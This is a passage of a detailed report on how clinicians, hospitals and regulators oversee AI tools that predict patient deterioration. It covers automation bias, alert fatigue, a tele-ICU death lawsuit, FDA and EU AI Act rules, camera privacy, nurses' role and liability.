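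Another simulation study, with 223 healthcare professionals, found the same pattern. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since someone who is right half the time can't become ten times as likely to be right. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise that person's accuracy from 50% to 91%.

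The same review reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Junior doctors may also benefit the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, cites research in which AI improved accuracy most among the most junior readers. But experienced doctors can need the help too. Emergency specialists in the 2026 study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

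A remote reviewer may be especially prone to automation bias because checking the AI's output is harder from another building. Someone at the bedside can take a minute to count a patient's breaths, but the reviewer has to ask a busy nurse to do it or trust the number on the screen.

### Ignoring a right one

Staff who have seen many false alerts can stop responding to true ones. In the study of a cardiac-arrest predictor on general wards, staff apparently did not act on about two thirds of the correct alerts, although some arrests may have happened before anyone had time to respond.

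The same study shows why this is hard to change. About 98% of the patients without a response did not have an arrest. Each time a nurse ignores an alert and no arrest follows, ignoring the next one seems more reasonable, and a nurse may go years without seeing a case where one does.

Staff sometimes leave alerts unanswered for reasons other than disbelief. In UCHealth's failed pilot, bedside nurses were too busy with patients who were already sick. In the Virginia trial of the CoMET display, staff were not required to respond to a rising score. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, argues that "predicts deterioration" is too vague a purpose for a tool, and that its makers should be able to name the action it is meant to change, such as a reassessment or a transfer. An alert that calls for a full set of observations within 15 minutes gives a nurse a specific task, and a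 manager can check afterwards whether anyone did it.

Hospitals can also make the problem worse by removing people who filter alarms. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and warn the nurses. Wilkins calls the replacement AI, while the hospital describes it as upgraded monitoring technology that brings information "closer to the bedside". Either way, nurses may have to deal with false alarms that technicians now filter out. The effect on patients will depend on how many false alarms the new technology suppresses and whether it also suppresses real ones.

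### Patients whom the system did not flag

At Kaiser Permanente, about half of the patients who deteriorate never trigger an alert. The system leaves these patients no worse off as long as ward staff watch them as closely as they did before it was introduced. The risk is that staff will take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is safe, though Kaiser's results showed no evidence of this.

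These patients depend on someone at the bedside noticing that they are unwell. Doctors are not reliable at this. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a Toronto study in which doctors' predictions of death in hospital or the need for intensive care were right less than a third of the time. Nurses see patients more often, and many hospitals let them call the rapid response team simply because they are worried.

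*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, a 2025 study of past records, compared two groups of rapid response calls: those nurses made only because they were worried, and all others. After adjustment for age, an early warning score above 5 and other factors, patients in the worry-only group were 57% less likely to go to intensive care. This held whether or not their vital signs were abnormal. The researchers conclude that worried nurses call early enough to prevent transfers.

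That may be true, but the result doesn't prove it. The transfer rate would be just as low if nurses often worried about patients who were fine, because few of those patients would need intensive care either. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many patients got worse when nurses were worried but nobody called the team.

The CONCERN trial offers better evidence that nurses' worry is useful, because deaths were less common where staff could see a score based on nurses' charting. This suggests that nurses had noticed something doctors could use, but it doesn't show how many of those patients NEWS or eCART would have missed. The Mayo Clinic's delirium study could help answer that, because it records nurses' worry whether or not anything has happened.

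When a patient looks calm and nobody has measured anything for hours, as with the surgical patient at 01:00, the nurse sees no reason to intervene and the algorithm has no new data to trigger an alert. Only more frequent measurements can protect patients in this situation.

### The death of Conor Hylton

Oversight can also fail after everyone has recognised that a patient is getting worse. Medical Brief's *US hospital sued after man dies under ICU telehealth care*, which retells a CNN report, describes the case of Conor Hylton, a 26-year-old dental student. He went to the emergency department of Bridgeport Hospital's Milford Campus in Connecticut on 14 August 2024 with severe stomach pain. His diagnoses included pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), dehydration and alcohol withdrawal. Staff moved him to intensive care at 00:38, after his blood pressure fell, his heart raced and he became agitated.

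The ICU relied on remote critical-care doctors that night. At about 04:30 Hylton became unresponsive and appeared to have a seizure. Staff inserted a breathing tube but could not save him. Lukyanova (2026), in *Death by Telehealth*, reports that the doctor directing the resuscitation was speaking over a wall-mounted screen from an office 12 miles away.

The Connecticut Department of Public Health concluded in July 2025 that the hospital "failed to ensure quality medical care was provided", that nursing assessments had not followed the doctor's order, and that staff had not communicated the patient's needs effectively. These findings are public mainly through the family's complaint, which Law&Crime's *'No on-site doctor'* quotes. Citing investigation documents referenced in the lawsuit, Medical Brief reports that the patient received a breathing tube late, partly because no doctor was there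 in person. A doctor from the emergency department came to help but did not know where the ICU was, which caused a ten-minute delay. According to the documents, the hospital also broke its own policy by not telling the family that the patient had got worse.

Hylton's family sued on 31 March 2026, according to Nurse.org's *Patient Dies in Telehealth ICU With No Doctors Present*. An expert opinion filed with the complaint says that no on-site doctor assessed him in the almost four hours between his arrival in the ICU and the apparent seizure. A hospitalist (a doctor who looks after ward patients) was in the building but allegedly never saw him. The complaint also says that the ICU nurse seems to have contacted the remote service only for sedation orders, and that nobody carried out the ordered checks for alcohol withdrawal. According to Fierce Healthcare, the lawsuit also alleges that the staffing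 model raises profits by letting the hospital treat more patients with fewer critical-care specialists. The family says it would never have agreed to the ICU if it had known the risks.

Yale New Haven Health, which owns the hospital, says it is committed to safe, high-quality care and can't comment on the lawsuit. A spokesperson told the Hartford Courant that its remote team works closely with nurses, doctors and critical-care specialists on site. That describes the model in general but doesn't explain who was responsible for Hylton that night. The hospital declined to tell CNN what the remote doctor's duties were.

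The case concerns remote staffing, and published accounts of the complaint report no allegation that an AI system failed. Yale New Haven Health's *Now in a new location, Tele-ICU team marks 10 years of growth* says tele-ICU nurses use eCART at two of the health system's other hospitals but does not mention its use at Milford.

A better algorithm would probably have made little difference, because staff already knew that Hylton was getting worse and had moved him to the ICU for that reason. At least two doctors were in the building, but if the allegations are right, neither was clearly responsible for going to his bed, and the remote doctor could not go. Chatterjee argues that a doctor standing beside a very sick 26-year-old would have known to call his parents.

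### Remote doctors or no specialist at all

In *Why tele-critical care fails the sickest ICU patients*, critical-care doctor Corl (2026) describes a similar failure from the bedside doctor's point of view. A woman with a severe infection after childbirth was improving when Corl went home, but her heart stopped that evening. A remote doctor covering seven or eight ICUs directed the resuscitation by video, wrote a short note and moved on without calling Corl or the obstetrician. The next morning, Corl worked out in less than ten minutes that some infected placenta was still in her womb. She died later that day. This is only Corl's account, and an earlier operation might not have saved her.

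Corl argues that remote doctors get no handover, can't examine the patient and don't follow the case from day to day. A hospital could fix the first problem by requiring a phone call at the start of each night, but the others are harder to fix. Corl also cites a 2024 randomised trial of more than 17,000 patients, evidently TELESCOPE, as proof that the benefit of specialists disappears when they work remotely. But TELESCOPE did not compare remote specialists with specialists at the bedside, so it can't show this.

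Defenders of tele-ICUs reply that many hospitals have no intensivist (critical-care specialist) to replace. Dr Laudanski said on a podcast from the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine that rural hospitals are almost constantly understaffed and find it very hard to recruit, so they can provide critical care only with a remote team. Michael Ries, who formerly headed a Chicago programme, acknowledges that a specialist at the bedside around the clock can reduce deaths significantly. But he estimates in Chicago News Weekly's *Tele-ICUs already being used at hospitals in Illinois* (2026) that only 15% to 20% of hospitals with ICUs have intensivists.

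The two sides disagree mainly about remote care in towns and cities, where Corl says large hospital systems use remote doctors to avoid paying for someone on site. Corl accepts remote care in isolated hospitals, ideally for the less complicated patients and to stabilise the others before transfer. The Hylton family's lawyer makes the same point about Milford as Corl does about towns and cities, since it is a short drive from two larger hospitals. Jeremy Kahn, who studies telemedicine at the University of Pittsburgh, told CNN that he thinks hospitals rarely use a remote doctor in place of one on site. He also called the professional guidelines on tele-ICUs "pretty vague".

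Human oversight can also fail when a remote service closes. Gieger (2026), in *Dartmouth Health says it needs to close telehealth services*, reports that the New Hampshire health system expects to end its remote intensive care and emergency services because it can't afford them without outside support. The closure would affect five Vermont hospitals and others in the region. If these hospitals can't hire specialists, their patients will have less expert help.

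### Which remedies work?

A guaranteed bedside responder is the best-supported of the proposed remedies, although no study described here isolates its effect. AI explanations have been tested most directly, with mostly disappointing results.

Explanations of an AI's output are meant to help clinicians notice when its reasoning is bad. In Jabbour's experiment, they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tested the idea in a simulated ICU in London. Doctors examined a mannequin with sepsis, prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs, then saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations but did not look longer at the explanations beside them. The study had only 19 doctors, so it could have missed a modest difference.

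Explanations may also add little when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the additional gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

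Explanations that people can check may work better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that such explanations helped readers look for the evidence on chest X-rays. But each X-ray always came with the same advice, right or wrong, so the study can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the image. For a deterioration alert, an equivalent explanation would be "24 breaths a minute, measured at 01:00", which a nurse can verify at the bedside. A list of the model's most influential variables gives the nurse much less to check.

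A screen could show uncertainty as a range, such as a risk of 3% to 20%, or state that the data are too unusual for a prediction. COMPOSER does the latter by labelling such cases "indeterminate", but its tests on old records don't show whether nurses respond sensibly to that label. A hospital would have to specify the response, for instance by requiring fresh observations whenever the software can't give a score.

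*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends that clinicians form their own view before seeing the software's, and pause when the two conflict. These are sensible ideas. The mammogram study created trust by starting with ten correct suggestions, and simulations with wrong advice could reduce it. But a doctor who spots planted errors in training may still miss a rare one at 04:00, so a hospital would need to repeat the simulations once staff were back at normal work. Forming a view first is also difficult for a remote reviewer, who usually opens the chart because of the alert. The software could at least hide the exact risk until the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

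**Staffing limits.** One reason to limit how many ICUs a remote doctor covers is that emergencies can overlap. If each ICU urgently needs the doctor for 30 minutes once in a 12-hour night, a doctor covering eight ICUs would spend 3.5 hours on seven of them. An urgent call from the eighth would then have about a 29% chance of coming while the doctor was busy. With four ICUs, the chance falls to about 13%. This calculation shows how delays arise, but it doesn't establish which limit would save lives. A limit based on the number of patients also wouldn't account for how sick they are, and eight quiet units may need less attention than two full of unstable patients.

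**Audits of dismissed alerts.** Suppose a reviewer dismisses 80 alerts, and two of them are for patients who later deteriorate. A manager who checks 20 at random has a 56% chance of missing both. It would be more efficient to check every patient who deteriorated for an earlier dismissed alert, which would find both. This only works if staff keep truthful records. *Connecticut hospital takes action in wake of patient death* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes another death in 2024, at Middlesex Hospital, where a staff member assigned to watch a restrained patient admitted recording observations without checking the patient's condition. Electronic logs of when a reviewer opened a chart or camera feed would be harder to fake than a ticked box.

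One remedy is **a guaranteed bedside responder**. The evidence for it comes from Kaiser's programme, which probably reduced deaths and had a rapid response nurse always on duty as one of its parts. The other remedies can only improve the decision to send someone, so they achieve nothing if nobody comes.

The responder also needs the right skills. A rapid response nurse could have examined Hylton soon after he reached the ICU and insisted that a doctor come, but he eventually needed someone who could insert a breathing tube. A hospital without a critical-care doctor at night would have to name that person and a substitute at the start of each shift, and make sure both know the way to the ICU.

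## What do regulators require, and what say do patients and nurses have?

The FDA can't require a hospital to keep a responder on duty, because it regulates what companies sell, not how hospitals staff their wards. Before regulating warning software, it has to decide whether the product is a medical device.

### The line between a device and exempt software

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

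1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

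Under the first criterion, repeated measurements count as a pattern, but routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally don't. The surgical patient's observations at 22:00 and 04:00 would probably pass, but a camera that measured his breathing every minute would not. FDA also treats hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen as a pattern, but it has set no exact cutoff between hourly and six-hourly readings.

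Most urgent alerts fail the fourth criterion. FDA reasons that clinicians who must act quickly have no time to check the basis for the software's advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that FDA supports this concern with a single paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The complaint about the citation is fair, but later experiments have shown that wrong advice from software lowers clinicians' accuracy. Those experiments provide weaker evidence that urgency makes the problem worse.

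Two of FDA's examples of software that counts as a medical device closely match the systems hospitals use to detect deterioration. One analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician. The other detects sepsis from a patient's information and raises an alarm.

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave only one recommendation was a device. FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It treats single risk scores the same way. FDA had defended some of its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against the earlier guidance, according to National Law Review.

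The revision changes little for deterioration alerts, since most still fail the fourth criterion, though some cases are arguable. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, an official says that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. A company might therefore claim the exemption for a list of patients to discuss on the morning round, when doctors have time to check the reasons, but claiming it for an alert at 01:00 would be much harder.

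### What three kinds of product had to show

FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis predictor on 30 April 2026 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The predictor reads 115 items from the patient's record and displays "Sepsis Risk High" when the risk crosses a threshold. FDA's (2026) summary covers 7,732 emergency visits and hospital stays at four hospitals.

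| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Visits or stays with sepsis that the software flagged within 24 hours of its onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| Visits or stays without sepsis that it never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

The company's target for each of the first two measures was a confidence interval with a low end above 80%. The software met the target on the second measure, but on the first the low end was 74.2%. It would have had to catch about 198 of the 233 cases to meet that target. FDA cleared it anyway, based on what the summary calls the totality of its performance.

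The comparison device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's software covers all adults in emergency departments and hospital wards, about 3% of whom had sepsis in the study. FDA took this difference into account when it accepted the software's low share of correct flags. That is reasonable, because a smaller share of any predictor's flags are correct when the event is rarer. A more serious weakness is that a flag could count as correct even if it came after sepsis had begun, so the 79.4% is not the share of cases caught early. The software also uses medication and consultation orders, which may reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, as they probably did in the Epic Sepsis Model.

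Bayesian Health also tested whether users understood the display, simulated missing data and wrote a plan for monitoring accuracy after sale. It did not have to show that patients did better, and neither did AgileMD when FDA cleared eCART in 2024. According to the clearance summary republished by Innolitics, FDA's rules for that type of device require a test on independent data, an assessment of whether users might misread the output, and a label stating how far ahead the warning comes. AgileMD compared eCART with CLEWICU, although CLEWICU predicts different events in sicker patients.

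Both products carry instructions not to rely on them alone. The FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because clinicians lack time to check them, but it clears these products on the understanding that clinicians will also use their own judgement.

The Epic Deterioration Index, the score built into Epic's record software, resembles FDA's example of a deterioration alert that counts as a device. However, the guidance isn't binding, and the index appears to have no published FDA clearance. A separate federal programme certifies record systems. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified systems must disclose detailed information about the predictive tools they supply, in what officials call an AI "model card". The tools don't have to meet a minimum accuracy. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the federal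 health-technology office (ASTP/ONC) has proposed removing the disclosure requirement. Without it, a hospital would have to demand the information in its contract or test the score on its own patients, which it should do anyway.

Whether a room camera counts as a medical device depends on what its maker sells it to do. FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even one taken for another reason. Software that measures breathing from video is therefore a device, while a camera that only connects a nurse to a video call or counts people in the room for scheduling probably isn't. Fall detection is harder to classify. FDA already classes simple under-mattress bed-exit alarms as low-risk devices that need no review before sale, and a maker might argue that its camera does the same job. A hospital could then install cameras in every room before FDA had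 seen any evidence of their accuracy. If the hospital later used them to detect deterioration, it could not assume that their original status still applied.

### The European duty of human oversight

In the EU, medical device law requires an independent body to assess most software that monitors vital signs or informs treatment. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in devices that need such an assessment. Many decision-support tools in intensive care count as high-risk, as de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*.

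Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The legal duties therefore fall on the maker and the hospital, so a nurse who misses something has not personally broken Article 14.

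Medical device law already requires makers to reduce errors in use, so it overlaps with the AI Act, and makers can combine much of the paperwork. The AI Act is more explicit about automation bias and about people's power to disregard the software. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. Oversight would then depend mainly on device law.

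The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments now in force moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI embedded in products covered by other EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary. Most deterioration predictors would probably fall under the later date, but triage software may have to comply eight months earlier because the Act's stand-alone list includes emergency patient triage. Systems already on sale before their date are largely exempt unless the maker significantly changes the design, so hospitals could keep using some predictors for years without Article 14 applying.

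### Can a nurse with many patients oversee the software?

A nurse can dismiss an alert with one click, but she may need a fresh set of observations to judge whether she should, and taking them takes about five minutes. Whether she has time depends on how many alerts she gets. Under the assumptions of the earlier 100-bed estimate, a nurse with eight patients would get an eCART alert about once every six shifts if the hospital silenced repeats, or nearly two per shift if eCART alerted on every high score. Either rate is manageable on most nights, though perhaps not when another patient is already deteriorating.

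At UCHealth, a remote nurse watches up to 500 patients. With the same alert rates and three minutes per chart, reviewing only first alerts would take 30 minutes of a 12-hour shift. Reviewing every high score would take more than five and a half hours, which would be feasible only if little else happened during the shift.

Noticing what the software has missed is much harder. Even if the remote nurse did nothing else all shift, she would have less than a minute and a half per patient. She could notice a complete system failure, but she could not reliably find individual patients with falsely low scores. A hospital that relies on her to find them meets the duty only on paper. There is also little evidence that knowing about automation bias protects people from it.

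Stopping the system safely also requires a fallback. If a ward has cut back manual observations because a camera takes them, switching the camera off leaves patients with less monitoring than they had before the hospital installed it.

### Filming patients, visitors and staff

Hospitals don't always need consent to film a patient for care. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, lets them use identifiable information for treatment without written permission, though state laws may add rules, especially on recording sound. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as sensitive but allows hospitals to use it in care without consent if they inform patients. Researchers usually need either consent or an ethics committee's approval to proceed without it.

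Many hospitals do more than the minimum. For example, AdventHealth's staff ask before turning a camera on, and UCHealth's staff tell the patient or family that the camera is on. Asking is difficult when a patient is delirious or asleep, which is when monitoring may matter most. A hospital could instead ask at admission, explain what the software looks for and let patients change their minds.

A right to switch the camera off creates gaps in monitoring. In the Oxford study, staff covered the camera for about three hours a day. Such gaps are reasonable for privacy during washing, but if a nurse forgot to uncover the camera at 22:00, the surgical patient would again be unmonitored until 04:00. The software should report a camera that stays covered past a set time, and if the patient wants it to stay covered, he should go back to ordinary observations.

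Privacy also depends on where the software runs. A computer in the room can send out a breathing rate and delete the video at once. Sending video to a remote reviewer or a company's servers exposes it to more people and to theft. But if the hospital keeps no video, it can't find out why the software gave a false alert or what a reviewer saw before dismissing a true one. The hospital could keep short clips from around the time of each alert for a limited period, with strict rules on who may watch them.

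Depth images hide skin and most facial detail, but they aren't anonymous, since anyone with the room number and the time can look up the patient. The same is true of blurred video.

Cameras also capture visitors and staff, and a patient's consent doesn't cover them. Software such as LookDeep's, which reports how long a patient was alone, also records how often someone came in. A manager could use that record to judge individual nurses. Staff can't easily refuse a camera at work, so they need a rule against using the data for discipline, ideally agreed before installation.

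### Nurses and patients in the FORSEE project

The Dutch FORSEE project gave nurses an unusually large role in designing its deterioration camera. According to *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, the project's funder required a user committee that included nurses, and a research nurse joined the core team. The researchers held four focus groups with nurses and interviewed 11 nurses and 8 patients. The patient interviews covered trust, safety and privacy.

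Nurses' feedback led the team to add a manual camera shutter for when a nurse or patient wants privacy. Nurses on the ward measure vital signs three times a day, which the developers saw as work a camera could save. In interviews, the nurses said they valued these visits because they could talk to patients, comfort them and notice how they looked. Many feared that with automatic readings, patients who needed no other care and asked for nothing might get fewer visits, a problem that accuracy tests would have missed.

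At five minutes per visit, three daily rounds of eight patients take two hours. A camera could save that time, but patients could lose the contact that comes with the visits. Some nurses expected little change because they would still go in for wound care and patients' requests. Most were positive about detecting deterioration earlier, but one said of the camera, "I hope they won't use it as a full-time nurse".

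These views come from one ward, and a project researcher helped conduct the interviews, which may have made nurses less critical. The camera was still in testing, so the nurses were also imagining the finished product. Their involvement changed the design, but the paper doesn't describe any power for nurses or patients to stop the project. Dutch law gives employees more power over installation, because an employer generally needs the works council's consent for a system that can monitor staff.

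### Unions and the right to override

US nurses' unions have been more hostile. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association demonstrated against AI at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco. The association's parent union, National Nurses United, argues that employers use such technology to replace nurses' judgement and reduce bedside care. It also objects to staff surveillance and wants employers to prove that a tool is safe before they use it. Kaiser Permanente replied that its AI tools do not make medical decisions and that its clinicians remain at the centre of care.

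The objection that software replaces staff does not apply well to Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor, which added remote nurses. It applies much better to the Ohio hospital that is replacing its telemetry technicians.

No US federal law appears to give nurses a general right to override an algorithm. A 2025 Oregon law bars software from using the title of nurse, but it doesn't cover overrides. Nurses therefore depend mostly on contracts and hospital policy for protection, such as UMass Memorial's assurance to nurses who override its triage software. Such a policy protects a nurse from her employer, but it can't stop a patient from suing. It also doesn't help a nurse who is allowed to disagree with the software but has no time to examine the patient.

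### Who is liable?

Software can't be held responsible in court, so liability falls on the clinician, the hospital, the maker or more than one of them. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that responsibility depends on the jurisdiction, the system's intended use and how closely people oversee it.

Suppose a remote reviewer dismissed the surgical patient's 01:00 alert because the patient looked asleep. In a US malpractice case, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful reviewer would have requested observations first. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It could also be directly at fault, for instance if it gave the reviewer too many patients to check alerts properly. If the reviewer had requested observations and they were normal, the dismissal would be much easier to defend, even if the patient deteriorated later.

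It is less clear how much an alert changes what a careful clinician has to do. Nearly nine in ten of Bayesian Health's flags were wrong, so a clinician could argue that dismissing one was reasonable. The patient's family could answer that catching sepsis would have been well worth five minutes of observations. Courts appear to have decided few such cases. The Hylton lawsuit concerns remote staffing, not an algorithm, but it could help clarify how responsibility is divided between remote and bedside clinicians.

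If the software never gave an alert, the patient might sue the maker. 510(k) clearance generally doesn't protect a maker from such claims, but US courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product under liability law. The maker could cite the instruction not to rely on the software alone and argue that the clinician should have noticed the problem instead of trusting a low score. Clinicians can also be blamed for dismissing a high score.

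The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective predictor will have to prove the defect and, in most cases, that it caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. One missed case may not be enough to prove a defect, because a predictor that works as designed can miss half of all deteriorations. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still determines whether a clinician or hospital was negligent.
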